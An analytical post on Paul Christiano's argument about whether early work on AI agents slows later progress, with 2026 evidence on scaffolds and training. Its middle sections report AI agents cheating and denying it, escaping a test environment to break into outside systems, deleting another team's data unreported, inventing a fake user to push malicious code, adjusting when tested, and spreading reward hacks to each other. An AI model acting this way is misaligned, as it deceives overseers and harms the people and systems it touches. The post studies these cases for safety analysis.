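Christiano guessed that speeding up AI progress by one day through better agents would slow later progress by about half a day. He was sympathetic to any estimate from 0 to 0.9 days.

Suppose that without early work on agents, AI would spend 1,000 days in a fairly safe stage and then 300 days in a risky one. Early work shortens the safe stage by 100 days. If the risky stage lengthens by half that amount, it lasts 350 days. Progress in the risky stage is then slower, but the stage starts 100 days sooner and ends 50 days sooner.

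Whether this is a good trade depends on how people use the time. Christiano thought a day of technical safety work would be about twice as valuable once AI was very powerful, because researchers could study real failures in systems like the ones they worried about. He expected an even higher ratio for policy work, since governments mostly respond to what AI can already do.

Let *r* be the number of days returned for each day of acceleration, and *v* the value of a later day relative to a day now. The acceleration costs one day now and returns *r* days worth *v* each, so it is worthwhile if

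r × v > 1

The table gives the net gain or loss, in present days, for each day of acceleration.

| Days returned (r) | Later day worth the same (v = 1) | Worth twice as much (v = 2) | Worth four times as much (v = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

Christiano's guesses of 0.5 for *r* and 2 for *v* give a net gain of exactly zero. If no time is recovered later, early work is a loss however valuable later days are. If 0.9 days are recovered for each day lost, early work breaks even when a later day is worth about 11% more than a present one. Early work can make later progress slower and smoother and still be a net loss, as when *r* is 0.5 and *v* is 1.

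Suppose one team finds an improvement in January that another would have found in December. If nothing else changes, AI is ahead of where it would have been for eleven months and then loses the whole lead, so *r* is 1. It is lower if the early success lets people start sooner on the next improvement, or attracts money that speeds up other work.

Christiano pointed out that *r* can't be positive for every kind of progress. If every part of AI moved ahead by a day, powerful AI would arrive a day sooner and none of that day would be recovered later, so *r* must average zero across all kinds of progress. He thought that *r* was above zero for neglected areas and probably for all software, and well below zero for computer chips.

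He also thought, as an extreme example of the benefit of early investment, that the risk from AI would have been lower if people had somehow trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, using many more of the worse computers of the time. Further progress would then have been enormously expensive, and therefore slower and easier to regulate.

### Why he favoured publishing but not a deliberate push

Christiano tentatively guessed that faster progress on agents would do slightly more good than harm, but he would still have hesitated to speed it up on purpose. He thought better agents would attract investment to AI in general, which would leave less time to deal with the risks. He also thought speeding up agents would be an inefficient way to improve safety, because developers were already looking for the same improvements.

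Publishing what agents could do was useful in itself. A company that underestimates its model may secure it too weakly, and a government may not act until it sees a dangerous ability demonstrated. Christiano thought that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing such information were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from the acceleration it caused. Model developers already have a good sense of what their models can do, so publication mostly informs everyone else.

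The possibility of a very large overhang made him more confident in this view. He thought that if GPT-4 could already have transformed the world with the right scaffold, the most important thing would be to notice this and slow the development of stronger models.

One reader replied that the answer depends on what people would build anyway. In 2023 somebody told a version of AutoGPT, called ChaosGPT, to destroy humanity. A careful test that imitates such an agent shortly before users build it adds little danger, but building a much better one than users would have managed is harder to defend.

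### Agents made of readable steps

Christiano separately claimed that agents are an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. He had in mind agents like AutoGPT, which divide a goal into steps written in ordinary language and have the model carry out each one. Such an agent takes steps a person would approve of, so the model's sense of what people find acceptable affects every part of the plan. People can also read the steps and intervene. A good scaffold lets a weaker model reach a given level of ability, and a weaker model is less likely to be able to deceive its developers.

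He thought such agents might become as useful as people before any serious *reward hacking* appeared. Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task.

A critic in the comments doubted that agents would keep this form. Dividing tasks into steps hardly improved performance at the time, and the critic expected developers to train agents end to end, by reinforcement learning on whole tasks in complicated environments. Such training rewards the result, whether or not people can follow how the agent got there, and the critic considered it one of the least safe ways to build agents. Christiano replied that end-to-end training would probably change agents' performance only marginally. He also expected the trained models to keep using steps and tools that people could broadly understand.

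The critic was right about the training, since developers now use reinforcement learning inside their own scaffolds. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for office and professional work, reports that a model trained this way can learn to find information that has dropped out of its context. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) gives outside researchers software for training a model this way through almost any existing scaffold. Its models outperformed open models of similar size on nearly all benchmarks, and in some cases outperformed models several times larger.

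That difference is more than marginal, and so is the gain from GPT-4o to o3, which came almost entirely from post-training. But Christiano was right that models would keep writing out their reasoning and using human tools such as command lines and files.

### Cheating in 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute gave five leading models hacking tasks with set rules. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five broke the rules and that most would not admit it when asked. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, gives rates from 7.8% of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Some models looked up published answers, and some attacked systems outside the task. Reading the models' written reasoning did not reveal every case, so readable reasoning is a less reliable safeguard than Christiano had hoped.

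The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, covers more ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and filed no report. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) also gives rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

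Reinforcement learning evidently doesn't lead to a fixed rate of cheating, and some developers have kept the rate low in these tests. However, the lowest rates may understate how often models cheat. In a November lecture reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano said that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust to what they think the evaluator wants.

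His forecast that useful agents would come before serious reward hacking has not held up. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to a hacking test. At the time, the best available agent still failed more than four-fifths of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

This is weaker evidence against the claim that readable steps are safer, because Christiano was describing agents that get most of their ability from the scaffold, and the agents developers built get most of theirs from training. A fair test would compare the two kinds at equal ability, which neither Gray Swan nor the AI Security Institute tried to do.

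Agents that can read each other's work can also pick up cheating from it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

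A person who reads such a record can trace how the cheating spread, which would be much harder if the agents exchanged unreadable data. But a cheat that has been caught can still spread if it stays where other agents can find it. A scaffold could delete rejected work from the shared record, though this would also hide honest mistakes that other agents might have learned from.

By November 2026, Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton had argued in Toronto that developers reward a model for its score rather than for helping people, so models learn to game the grading (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Their criticism included training on human feedback, which Christiano had helped to invent.

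He described a test in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on a public site and then invented a second user to persuade the person in charge to accept it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which seems to discuss the same incident, attributes it to weak security, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. The model was deliberately run without its usual safeguards against hacking. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for only the next few generations of models.

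### What could cancel the returned time

Christiano's half-day figure depends on agents drawing only a limited amount of extra money into the rest of AI, but successful agents such as Claude Code do help to pay for larger models. Suppose each day of faster progress on agents also brings the training of stronger models forward by 0.3 days, none of which is regained later. The time lost then rises to 1.3 days, and a later day has to be worth 2.6 times a present one to make up for it.

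Early work may also make later work easier. A critic of overhang arguments in general noted that the rush to build large models had produced faster chips and better training methods, which lower the barriers for latecomers. Christiano had considered whether progress builds momentum in this way. He thought the previous ten years of AI were evidence against it, but admitted that he had not fully worked it out.

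This problem is acute for coding agents because they speed up AI research. If METR is right that AI's help is probably the main reason Anthropic's models have been improving twice as fast, early work on coding agents made later progress faster, and *r* for such work could be negative. But if developers had neglected agents until 2027, a good scaffold might then have sped up research all at once, when models were much stronger. Early agents may have made the acceleration start sooner and build up more gradually.

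Christiano no longer expects a gradual change. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano's main near-term worry is the automation of AI development, and he sees "very little chance" that the move to superintelligence will look smooth. Developers had stopped neglecting agents by then, so the danger he describes comes mainly from AI speeding up its own development, and much less from gains left untapped while agents were neglected.

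He now also wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He thinks better security would take at least months, possibly 6 to 12, and admits that few people share his view. In 2023 he was ambivalent about many kinds of pause.

Both positions can be reasonable, depending on the values of *r* and *v*. A pause loses *r* days later for each day it gains now, and each later day is worth *v* present days, so a pause is worthwhile if *r* × *v* is less than 1. In 2023 Christiano put *v* at 2 or more because the risky period lay ahead. If that period has begun, *v* may be no more than 1. With *v* at 1 and *r* at 0.5, a six-month pause loses three months later and is clearly worthwhile. However, Christiano's stated reason is security, and he might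 put *r* for training algorithms at a different value.

A further objection is that one team's early work hardly matters, because others soon have the same idea. Christiano noted that several people independently got GPT-3 to reason step by step within two months of its release. If others would have found an improvement two months later, finding it early can put AI ahead of schedule for only two months. Slower progress later then offsets nearly all of that lead, but the effect is small in either direction. He also expected general ideas to matter less than the tedious work of fitting agents to particular jobs. Much of that work is hard to do years in advance, since it depends on what models can do at the time.

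### Whether the easy gains are used up

Time horizons have grown faster during the heavy spending on agents since 2025 than they did in 2023. This might count as evidence against Christiano's claim that early investment in agents slows later progress, but it doesn't refute the claim, because computing power, training methods and AI's contribution to research all increased over the same period. Progress might have been faster still if developers had left all the work on agents until 2026. Nobody can observe that alternative, so nobody can directly measure whether, or by how much, the early work slowed later progress.

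The remaining gains from scaffolding are easier to study. *OpenForgeRL* states that recent progress on agent benchmarks has come as much from scaffolds as from stronger models. If that were true of programming, scaffolds would account for half of the 2.8 doublings a year in METR's trend, and running a model in a year-old scaffold would cut its time horizon by a factor of about 2.6. On METR's curve, a model that solved half of 45 tasks in the new scaffold would solve about nine fewer in the old one. But Liu and Han found a difference of at most one task when they ran Opus 5 in an old release of Claude Code.

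Developers have probably used up most of the easy gains from scaffolding on short programming tasks, but perhaps not on work that has no automatic score.

A better test would keep a set of open models and scaffolds from each year and run every model in every scaffold. If switching from 2025 scaffolds to 2026 ones improves results much less than switching from 2024 to 2025 ones did, the stored gains are running out. The test needs strong models as well as old ones, because an old model may be too weak to use a new scaffold. Researchers would also need to know how many months of engineering went into each scaffold, because a small gain might only mean that nobody had tried hard to improve it. If the gain was small despite a large effort, that would suggest the easy improvements are gone.

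Researchers could test Christiano's claim more directly by comparing fields, much as Fiszbein and colleagues compared factories near and far from hydroelectric plants. Programming attracted heavy investment in agents earlier than law or accounting did. If Christiano is right, scaffolds should bring rapid improvement when money reaches a neglected field, and smaller gains in programming over the same months. Part of that difference could arise because programming is easier to score. The comparison also leaves out anything that speeds up every field at once, such as better models paid for by the success of coding agents, so its estimate of *r* would be too high.
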